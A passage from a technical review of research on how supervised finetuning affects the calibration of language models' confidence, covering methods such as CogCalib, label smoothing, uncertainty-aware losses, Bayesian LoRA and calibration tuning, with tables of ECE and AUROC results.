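| Gemma 2 2B | +0.117 | +0.574 | −0.292 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.098 | +0.105 | +0.129 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.155 | +0.126 | +0.220 |

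Finetuning improved the ranking in 11 of the 12 translation and SQuAD results. The drops on GSM8K are doubtful because, before finetuning, each model has the same PRR there, apart from the sign, on all twelve measures and in every repetition. This would happen if the untuned models got no problems right, since there would be no right answers to rank above wrong ones.

Flores and colleagues note that an untuned model's output may not be an attempt at the task, so they also compared models after the first and last passes through the data. Longer training on answers alone did not generally ruin the ranking of answers by confidence. They report that PRR worsened in 110 of the 216 combinations, but significantly in only two. For average token probability, PRR improved in 15 of 18 combinations, by at most 0.161.

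The amount of training still matters to anyone relying on a particular measure. PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next, and the best measure early in training was not always the best later. The researchers also trained on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. With a fixed number of passes, the size of the training set made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations. Larger sets also meant more training steps, so the researchers repeated the test with 2,500 steps for every size, and 13 significant differences remained. At the study's usual batch size of eight, 2,500 steps is 200 passes over the smallest set and 10 over the largest, so this second test mostly compares different amounts of repetition.

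### Why token probabilities rise

Flores and colleagues labeled an answer relatively overconfident if its confidence rose and its quality fell between the first pass and the end of training, and relatively underconfident if the reverse happened. When they measured confidence by average token probability, overconfidence was more common than underconfidence in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The most extreme combination was Llama on SQuAD, where 51% of answers were relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. Flan-T5 was an exception, with 80% of its translations relatively underconfident.

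Some of the probability that SFT adds to its training answers carries over to similar outputs, whether or not they are correct, and average token probability tended to rise with each training pass. Confidence therefore partly reflects how familiar the text looks. For BART, token probability was weakly and positively related to an input's similarity to the training set on SQuAD and GSM8K, but not on translation. Confidence also changed when answer quality did not. Among pairs of BART's GSM8K answers whose order changed by confidence but not by quality, at least 98% included an answer whose confidence changed while its quality stayed the same.

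The study reports the opposite tendency, toward underconfidence, for a measure based on agreement between outputs. The measure scores agreement with BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, so a model that produces several good translations of a sentence can look unsure. The evidence for underconfidence is thin and comes mostly from translations by BART and Flan-T5, where 54% and 61% of outputs became relatively underconfident. The measure, as written, also gives higher values when outputs *disagree*. If the researchers treated it as confidence without reversing it, the apparent underconfidence means that outputs agreed more as the translations improved.

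Average token probability, used as a measure of confidence, was a weak guide to which answers were correct on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC rose in four of the six models and fell in two, but after full finetuning it was no higher than 0.64 in any of them. A ranking this poor is of little use for deciding which answers to check.

### Facts the model already knows

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured confidence directly and asked which training examples inflate it. They sampled answers from Llama3-8B to find which training questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, the model could already answer correctly. They then built six training sets of equal size, with the share of such questions ranging from none to all, and finetuned a copy of the model on each.

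ECE rose as the share of known facts grew, on OpenBookQA and on two other tests. Replacing a fifth of the new facts with known ones was enough to make ECE worse. With known facts only, accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, and average confidence exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. With new facts only, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, confidence also separated right from wrong answers better with new facts only, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for known facts only. The researchers found the same effect on ECE in three other models, and when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

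The loss explains much of this. When the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, more training can't make the answer more correct, but raising the probability to 0.99 still lowers the loss by 0.21 nats. On a set of known facts, the model's first choice is also almost always right, so near-certainty is the correct level of confidence there. The model then carries that confidence over to new questions, where its first choice is often wrong. When the training set includes new facts, the model's first choice on them is wrong, and the loss penalizes confidence in it.

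This doesn't mean developers should train only on new facts. Known questions are also easier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on new facts makes a model more likely to make things up. When they deleted a quarter of the known facts from ordinary training sets, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, another science test, but got worse on OpenBookQA.

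Their remedy, CogCalib, keeps all the data and treats the two kinds differently. After a short period in which the model learns the format of the answers, the training loss becomes

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha k \cdot \text{calibration term}$$

where α sets the strength of the correction, and *k* is 1 if the model already gives the right answer a high enough probability and 0 otherwise. The threshold for "high enough" is updated during training, using a few hundred questions on which the researchers compare the probability of the right answer with whether the model gets the question right. The calibration term can be label smoothing or another penalty on extreme probabilities. On multiple-choice tests this rule identified known facts with about 99% accuracy, and on two free-text tests with about 84%.

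The results below are for Llama3-8B with label smoothing as the calibration term:

| Test | Training questions | Error rate after plain SFT | ECE after plain SFT | ECE with CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 580 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,258 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 0.152 | 0.112 | 0.025 |
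| BoolQ | 8,427 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.020 |

After plain SFT, the ECE is close to the error rate on most of these tests. Endless training on a memorized set would make the two equal. On the small version of Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the model was right 78% of the time with an average confidence of about 98%. The medium version has almost four times as many training questions on the same task, and both error and ECE were lower.

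CogCalib cut ECE by more than half on every test without reducing accuracy. It also carried over to other subjects. A model trained on OpenBookQA with CogCalib had an ECE of 0.148 on psychology questions, compared with 0.234 after plain SFT. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished model's confidence with a single number, was less dependable. A number chosen on HotpotQA raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.127 to 0.407.

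Both the penalty and the choice of examples matter. Applying the same penalty to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy and gave worse calibration. Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy and ECE for CogCalib, so we don't know whether it also improved discrimination.

### Many noisy outcomes

Plain SFT can also produce excellent calibration. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a reader of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, would like or dislike a comment. Each model receives 3 to 71 of the reader's earlier reactions and answers with a single token, 1 or 0. The researchers trained the models for one epoch on 57,185 cases from 3,247 readers and tested them on 13,759 cases from 783 other readers.

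| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 0.590 | 0.0642 | 0.248 | 0.658 | 0.635 |
| Ministral 3 8B before SFT | 0.536 | 0.2004 | 0.294 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Ministral 3 8B after SFT | 0.758 | 0.0056 | 0.162 | 0.783 | 0.662 |

A smaller version of the model, with 3 billion parameters, improved almost as much, from an ECE of 0.165 to 0.009.

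The 8B model's average confidence barely changed, from about 0.74 to 0.75, so most of the drop in ECE came from accuracy rising to about that level. The rise in accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement, because an ECE of 0.0056 requires confidence to match accuracy at nearly every confidence level. The gap between confidence in right and wrong answers also grew, from 0.03 to 0.12.

The training differed from Wang and colleagues' in ways that make memorization harder. In a single pass over fresh data, every example is new to the model, so it can lower its loss only by learning patterns that generalize. The outcomes are also noisy, because readers with similar histories react differently to similar comments. A model that can't memorize thousands of such reactions does best by matching their frequencies, as in the 0.7 example. Because the answer is one token, cross-entropy directly trains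 the confidence that the researchers measured. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that SFT improved the calibration of the token that states a model's decision.

Schwager and colleagues didn't vary the number of passes, the size of the training set or the noise, so their study can't show which of these differences mattered most. It also covers only one family of models on one website. Both untuned models were poor at the task. About 61% of all reactions were likes, so always predicting "like" would have beaten them.

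## Supervised finetuning that keeps track of uncertainty

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent the overconfidence that plain SFT can cause. Some losses discourage confidence specifically where the model is wrong, while others discourage it regardless of whether the model is right. Bayesian methods train a distribution over the model's weights, so the final confidence is an average over many possible models.

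### A loss that separates right tokens from wrong ones

Krishnan and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a loss they call uncertainty-aware causal language modeling. (Causal language modeling is ordinary next-token training.) At each position in a training answer, let *p* be the probability of the model's top choice, and let *H* be the entropy of its probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, and the function tanh squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If the top choice matches the training answer, the token's loss is

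$$-(1-p)\,\log(1-\tanh H)$$

and if it doesn't, the loss is

$$-p\,\log(\tanh H)$$

The training loss averages the right tokens and the wrong tokens separately, then adds the two averages. Here is what two sets of probabilities cost in each case:

| The model's probabilities | Loss if the top choice is right | Loss if the top choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one token, 0.1 on another | 0.04 | 1.04 |
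| 0.5 on one token, 0.1 on each of five others | 1.18 | 0.05 |

Cross-entropy also penalizes a confident mistake heavily, but it corrects the mistake by raising the probability of the correct token. The new loss, as written, uses the correct token only to decide whether the model was right. After a mistake, it lowers the probability of the model's top choice and spreads the difference over all the other tokens.

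The separate averages keep mistakes from losing influence on the loss as they become rare, but they also mean that the loss is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model can't tell its right tokens from its wrong ones and gives all of them the same *p* and *H*. The total loss is the sum of the two formulas above, however many tokens the model got right. If only two tokens are possible at each position, the sum is lowest at a *p* of about 0.67, whether the model is right 60% or 95% of the time. The loss therefore favors higher confidence on right tokens than on wrong ones, but it doesn't tie overall confidence to accuracy, so we can't tell from theory alone whether calibration will improve.

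### How the loss performs on questions

Krishnan and colleagues tested the uncertainty-aware method on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. They trained LoRAs on a fifth of each dataset for three passes and tested on the rest. They trained the comparison models on the same data with the same settings, but used cross-entropy. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer.

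The table shows the results for two Llama 2 models. AUROC here uses semantic entropy, which measures how much five sampled answers differ in meaning. Selective accuracy is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as an evaluator discards the least certain ones.

| Model and test | Loss | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CoQA | Standard | 0.925 | 0.034 | 0.689 | 0.953 |
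| | Uncertainty-aware | 0.926 | 0.009 | 0.774 | 0.972 |
| 13B, CoQA | Standard | 0.941 | 0.032 | 0.691 | 0.966 |
| | Uncertainty-aware | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.769 | 0.979 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | Standard | 0.653 | 0.241 | 0.837 | 0.863 |
| | Uncertainty-aware | 0.711 | 0.209 | 0.842 | 0.893 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | Standard | 0.697 | 0.224 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| | Uncertainty-aware | 0.771 | 0.137 | 0.845 | 0.925 |

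The CoQA results are more convincing. Accuracy hardly changed, so the lower ECE must come from better confidence estimates. Discrimination also improved. The untuned 7B model had an AUROC of 0.747 on CoQA, which plain SFT lowered to 0.689 and the new loss raised.

On TriviaQA, discrimination barely changed, and most of the other gains could come from higher accuracy. The 13B model's accuracy rose by 7 points and its ECE fell by 9. The 7B model's accuracy rose by 6 points but its ECE fell by only 3, so its average confidence probably went up. Plain SFT had made both models less accurate than they were before finetuning, so part of the new loss's advantage is that it avoided this drop. All four ECEs are still large.

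During training with the new loss, entropy fell on right tokens and rose on wrong ones, as intended, whereas under cross-entropy it fell on both. Training with the new loss took about 6% longer.

Some of the improvement carried over to other data. A 7B model trained on CoQA with the new loss had an AUROC of 0.815 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.787 after plain SFT. When the same models wrote biographies, semantic entropy was barely better than chance with either loss (0.535 and 0.528). The new loss also made it easier to use the model's uncertainty to tell biomedical questions from CoQA questions, raising the AUROC from 0.790 to 0.906. However, the CoQA prompts included a passage and the biomedical ones didn't, so part of the separation may be due to the format.

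*Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces UQ4CT, which also uses correctness, but with a Brier score. UQ4CT trains several LoRAs as "experts", with a router that weights them for each question. The score pushes the weight on the two highest-weighted experts toward 1 when the model is right and toward 0 when it is wrong. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.044 with this method and 0.141 with plain LoRA.

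### Label smoothing as a ceiling on confidence

With a smoothing rate β and *K* possible tokens, the label-smoothing loss is

$$-(1-\beta)\log p_{\text{answer}} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

The second term grows very large if any token's probability approaches zero, so the loss is lowest when the right answer has probability 1 − β + β/*K* instead of 1.

Huang and colleagues finetuned three base models on the Tulu 3 instruction data, with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1, and tested them on MMLU. Smoothing lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama3-8B, from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral-7B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma2-2B, and changed accuracy by half a point or less. It also lowered ECE after training on two other instruction datasets, though with one of them, Alpaca, Llama3-8B's ECE was still 0.073, down from 0.113.

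It helped much less on one of the tests used by Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They finetuned Llama3-8B separately on three sets of science questions, and smoothing only reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.172 to 0.152. Simple arithmetic explains this. Their smoothing rate was 0.05, and with four options the best probability for the right answer is 0.9625. If the model learned to have exactly that confidence on every question, including new ones, its ECE would be 0.9625 minus its accuracy:

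| Test | Accuracy with smoothing | 0.9625 minus accuracy | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.798 | 0.164 | 0.152 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.919 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| SciQ | 0.928 | 0.034 | 0.032 |

The prediction is close in all three cases. Smoothing seems to have worked here mainly by capping confidence, which gives good calibration only when the cap is near the model's accuracy. A developer could choose the smoothing rate to match that accuracy, but would need to know in advance how accurate the model will be on new questions.

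### Small models with large vocabularies

Huang and colleagues found that smoothing clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, helped the 3B version less, and helped the 1B version least. They trace this to the network's last step, which multiplies the hidden state, a list of *D* numbers, by a large matrix to get one score for each of the *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

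If the internal numbers and the matrix are limited in size, so are the scores, and the top token can only get so far ahead of the others. The limit on the scores is ρ√*D*, where ρ combines the maximum size of the internal numbers with the most that the matrix can stretch them. The highest probability the model can give any token is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

With ρ set to 0.25 for illustration and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 can reach a probability of 0.99, but one with a hidden size of 2,048 can reach only 0.39. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the smaller model could reach 0.72. A model that can't become very confident has little overconfidence for smoothing to remove, and if it is underconfident, smoothing makes that worse.

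This is at best a partial explanation, because ρ isn't fixed. A small model can learn larger weights and become as confident as a large one. Gemma2-2B also doesn't fit the explanation well. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 puts on its scores, but a cap can only shrink scores, so it is hard to see how it would make overconfidence easier. The trend across the three Llama models is real evidence that smoothing can stop working, but the cause is less clear.

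Smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large, because the loss includes the score of every token. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation of the smoothed loss that needs about 1.2 GB for 8,192 tokens when training Gemma2-2B, compared with 28 GB for a standard implementation.

### An early checkpoint as an anchor

Xie and colleagues found that early checkpoints (copies of the model saved early in training) were often better calibrated than later ones and almost as accurate. When they finetuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early checkpoint and a late one, while ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and ECE from 0.024 to 0.031. They saw the same pattern in image classifiers.

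Instead of stopping early, their method, EUA-Cal, continues training while pulling the model's predictions toward those of the early checkpoint:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *p* is the current model's prediction, *p*<sub>early</sub> is the checkpoint's, and *q* is a second prediction made from the checkpoint's internal activations. To get *q*, the method averages the activations for each answer option over the training questions, giving more weight to questions where the checkpoint assigned the right option a high probability. For each question, an option then gets more probability the closer the question's activations are to that option's average.

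Apart from a constant factor and terms that don't depend on the current model, this is ordinary cross-entropy with a softer target:

$$\frac{y+\alpha\,p_{\text{early}}+\beta\,q}{1+\alpha+\beta}$$

where *y* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. EUA-Cal is thus a form of label smoothing in which the amount of smoothing depends on the question. With α and β both 0.2, suppose *p*<sub>early</sub> and *q* each give the right option 0.95. The target is 0.986. If they each give it 0.3, the target is 0.8.

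On ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal had an ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.172 for plain SFT, and its accuracy was 80.9% instead of 81.3%. EUA-Cal also reduced ECE from plain SFT's 0.065 to 0.017 on ARC-Easy and from 0.064 to 0.022 on SciQ. The choice of anchor mattered a great deal, since using a late checkpoint raised the ECE on ARC-Challenge to 0.097.

For the two ARC tests, the best "early checkpoint" of Llama3-8B was the base model, before any finetuning. For other combinations of model and test, the checkpoint used was either the base model or one with only 5 to 15 steps of finetuning. So in language models, EUA-Cal mostly preserves the calibration that pretraining produced.

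EUA-Cal also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, though less. After finetuning on ARC-Easy, ECE on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) was 0.125 with EUA-Cal, 0.218 with label smoothing and 0.254 with plain SFT. On ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal cut ECE from 0.183 to 0.093, but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.6%.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) introduces DART, a finetuning method that penalizes changes to the model's activations except along directions that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites. On a set of ambiguous questions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.090 with DART, 0.127 with plain LoRA, and 0.136 when DART used randomly chosen directions. The choice of directions therefore seems to matter.

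### Training a distribution over weights

Ordinary finetuning produces one setting of the weights. When the training set is small, many settings fit it about equally well but can give different answers to new questions. Suppose three settings all answer the training questions correctly, but on a new yes/no question they give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10. Ordinary finetuning might produce the first, with 99% confidence in "yes". Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.68, which reflects how little the training data determines the answer.

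Bayesian methods do this averaging systematically. They begin by choosing a *prior*, a probability distribution over weights, before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of weights that predict the data well, which gives the *posterior*. To answer a question, the model averages its predictions over the posterior.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network. Variational methods approximate it with a simpler distribution *q*, chosen to maximize

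$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim q}\bigl[\log p(\text{data}\mid W)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy objective, averaged over weights drawn from *q*. Alone, it would concentrate *q* on the single best setting of the weights, which is ordinary finetuning. The second part keeps *q* close to the prior and therefore spread out.

The choice of prior affects how the model behaves on inputs far from its training data. A common prior favors small weights. In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead use a prior that favors weights whose predictions are uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the training data. This targets the overconfidence that plain SFT can cause on unfamiliar inputs. They report significantly better calibration in image and text classification,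 and better detection of unfamiliar inputs. Such a prior presumably works better when the inputs used to build it resemble the unfamiliar ones that users later supply.

### Bayesian LoRA against plain LoRA

LoRA is a natural place for a distribution over weights because it trains so few of them. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two small matrices that LoRA adds to a layer as random. Each depends on an even smaller random matrix, nine by nine in most of the experiments, and training adjusts the distribution of these smaller matrices. Answering a question usually involves drawing four sets of weights and averaging their predictions. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with plain LoRA, and answering takes 2.8 times as long.

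They compared it with plain LoRA and several other methods on Llama-2-7B. One was temperature scaling. Another was the Laplace approximation, which finetunes normally and then estimates how far the weights could move from where they ended up without fitting the data much worse. The last two columns show the average cross-entropy on test questions, which is a proper score:

| Test | ECE, plain LoRA | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Laplace | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling | Cross-entropy, Bayesian-LoRA |
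|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.092 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

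Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than plain LoRA on every test, with slightly to moderately higher accuracy. Laplace had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on four of the six tests, and temperature scaling, which takes almost no extra compute, had a lower one on both ARC tests. But Bayesian-LoRA had a lower cross-entropy than temperature scaling on four tests, including both ARC tests, so its probabilities were better overall on those four, partly because it was more accurate.

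The paper's headline figure, an 84% reduction in ECE, comes from the small Winogrande result. Bayesian-LoRA's cross-entropy there is 0.79, which is surprisingly high for a model that is right 71% of the time with an ECE of 0.049. It is worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by assigning 50% to each of the two options every time. This could happen if a few answers were wrong with extreme confidence, or if the model put some probability on tokens other than the two options.

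Lin and colleagues also used label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 when training Bayesian-LoRA. Plain LoRA's accuracy and ECE on the small Winogrande set imply an average confidence of about 0.99. Smoothing would normally keep confidence below that, which suggests that the baseline was trained without it. If so, smoothing may account for some of Bayesian-LoRA's improvement over plain LoRA.

Bayesian-LoRA did comparatively well on unfamiliar subjects. After finetuning on OpenBookQA, the models answered MMLU questions on computer science, engineering, law and health. Averaged over the four subjects, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.355 for plain LoRA, 0.182 for temperature scaling, 0.172 for Laplace and 0.152 for Bayesian-LoRA. The method also helped larger models on competition math, cutting calibration error on the written reasoning from 0.122 to 0.058 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and from 0.090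 to 0.063 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, criticize both main Bayesian approaches, Laplace for considering only weights near the one solution that ordinary training found, and sampling methods for running the whole network several times for each question. Their method makes only the last layer random, so the earlier layers run once and the repeated step takes little compute. This works only if the earlier layers represent unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones. Standard LoRA can fail to do this because its updates often collapse to nearly a single direction, so they use a variant that keeps the directions separate.

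### What each method can learn about the model's errors

These methods use different information about which answers deserve low confidence, and label smoothing uses none. An early checkpoint retains the uncertainty that the model had before finetuning, so anchoring to it is valuable where the base model is calibrated. But if the base model is 95% sure that the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, anchoring helps preserve the mistake.

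A distribution over LoRA weights represents the uncertainty that remains after training on the *finetuning* data. Every sample from it shares the same frozen pretrained weights. If those weights strongly favor the answer "Almaty" and nothing in the finetuning data bears on the question, all the samples may strongly favor it too, and averaging them won't lower the confidence.

Such differences should be clearest in discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but these studies rarely measure it. Krishnan and colleagues do, using AUROC. For their language models, Xie and colleagues report only accuracy and two versions of ECE, and Lin and colleagues add cross-entropy. Temperature scaling can lower ECE without better separating right answers from wrong ones, but Xie and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

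Only Krishnan and colleagues' loss and UQ4CT directly use whether the model's own choice was right. But that information covers only the training questions, and if the model memorizes their answers, it has no more mistakes to learn from. Krishnan and colleagues' loss also checks each token separately, so if the training answer is "Astana" and the model's top choice for the first token is "The", the loss counts an error, even if the model would have gone on to write "The capital is Astana".

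## Training a model on which of its own answers were right

A more direct way to teach a model about its mistakes is to grade its complete answers and train it to predict the grades. "Astana" and "The capital is Astana" then get the same grade, so the wording of an answer no longer matters. Kapoor and colleagues established this method, which they call calibration tuning.

### Collecting and grading the answers

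The model answers questions with known answers, picking the most probable token at each step, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. Each training text consists of the question, the model's answer, and the query "Is the proposed answer correct?" with the options "(i) no" and "(ii) yes". Training raises the probability of the option that matches the grade. The model's self-evaluation confidence is the probability of "ii" relative to "i".

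The loss is cross-entropy on each answer's grade (right or wrong). This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibration. It also rewards discrimination, because any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones lowers the loss further.

Kapoor and colleagues took about 20,000 training questions from 16 existing datasets, mostly science, common sense and reading comprehension. They tested on MMLU, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each.

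Free-text answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones because different wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City", should both pass. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the grader. On five subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for a simple text match and 4.5 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded both the training and test answers, so if it was too lenient, a model could learn to be too confident and still look well calibrated.

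### How much of the model to train

The study compared three ways of predicting the grade. The simplest is a probe, a small neural network that takes the last-layer features of the unchanged language model as input. The second adds a LoRA to the language model, so that training can also change those features. The third drops the small network and trains the language model, with a LoRA, to answer the worded question above.

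The probe alone beat prompting on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions required changing the model's features, and the LoRA with the worded question worked best. This suggests that a small network can't extract all the useful information from the unchanged model's last layer.

Of the methods that needed no finetuning, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as the weaker finetuned versions did, but it was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Sampled confidence was well calibrated but separated right from wrong answers poorly. More accurate models were no better calibrated when prompted, and even the best of them was far worse at separating right from wrong answers than the weakest finetuned one.

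In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got well-calibrated self-evaluation from a 52-billion-parameter model by prompting alone, with 20 graded examples in the prompt. Without examples, calibration was poor and the model's confidence was usually close to 50%. Kapoor and colleagues' prompts for confidence had no such examples, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

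Later work confirmed that training on graded answers beats prompting. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 graded MMLU answers from another model, a different set for each model they studied:

| Whose answers | Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes/no question, no training | 0.219 | 0.807 |
| | Stated confidence, no training | 0.160 | 0.805 |
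| | Trained on graded answers | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| Gemma3-27B | Yes/no question, no training | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| | Stated confidence, no training | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| | Trained on graded answers | 0.037 | 0.811 |

One informal forum post, *Do Language Models know what they know?*, reports that calibration tuning of Phi-4 on about 20,000 examples was "not substantially better than baselines" in a preliminary trial. This is weak evidence, but the benefit may well be smaller for some models.

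Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use a model's confidence scores. In their study, 181 participants answered MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B. Participants followed the model's answer more often when a finetuned confidence score was high, and mostly ignored randomly generated scores. The finetuned scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

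### How many graded answers it takes

Graded answers are expensive in fields where only an expert can judge them. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the training with fewer graded examples, down to 200, and found that 1,000 were almost as useful as 20,000 on open-ended MMLU. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples.

The choice of questions also matters. An earlier workshop paper, *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), first finetuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions and then trained it on graded answers. The second step raised the share of grades that the model predicted correctly from 53% to 64% and lowered ECE from 0.153 to 0.121. ECE was higher, at 0.132, when both steps used the same datasets. This may be because a model makes fewer mistakes on questions it has already been trained on, so its grades on them overstate its accuracy on new questions.

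### Keeping the model close to its original predictions

The full training loss has a second part:

$$-\log p(\text{grade}) + \kappa\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{original}}, p_{\text{tuned}})$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of each distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from their midpoint. Here it compares the original and finetuned models' predictions for the answer tokens, and κ sets how strongly the loss penalizes a difference.

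Averaged over six models, this term reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It therefore mainly corrected the level of confidence and did little to improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

The workshop paper added the term to stop the finetuned model's answers from drifting away from the original's. That doesn't explain the better calibration, because in this method the original weights produce the answers and the LoRA only assesses them. More likely, the term makes it harder for the model to memorize the training grades, just as anchoring to an early checkpoint limits overconfidence in ordinary SFT. Neither paper tests this.

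### Transfer to other subjects and tasks

Calibration tuning carried over well to new subjects. Kapoor and colleagues' training data contained almost no social science, but the finetuned models' confidence estimates were about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on the rest of MMLU. Calibration tuning also carried over between question formats, although transfer from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse. On open-ended questions, a LoRA trained only on multiple choice beat a probe trained on open-ended questions.

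Programming was a harder test, because the training data contained none. The researchers gave three of the models 62 easy coding problems:

| Model | Solutions that were right | ECE, prompting | ECE, finetuned | AUROC, prompting | AUROC, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

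Discrimination improved in all three models, but calibration improved in only one. Llama's AUROC means little because it depends on how the model ranked only two correct solutions.

Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar pattern with a different kind of predictor. Their model estimates, before it answers, the probability that it will get the question right. For each training question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the loss was lowest at a confidence of two-thirds. They trained the 52-billion-parameter model either on trivia alone or on trivia, arithmetic, the last words of stories (LAMBADA) and Python functions:

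| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

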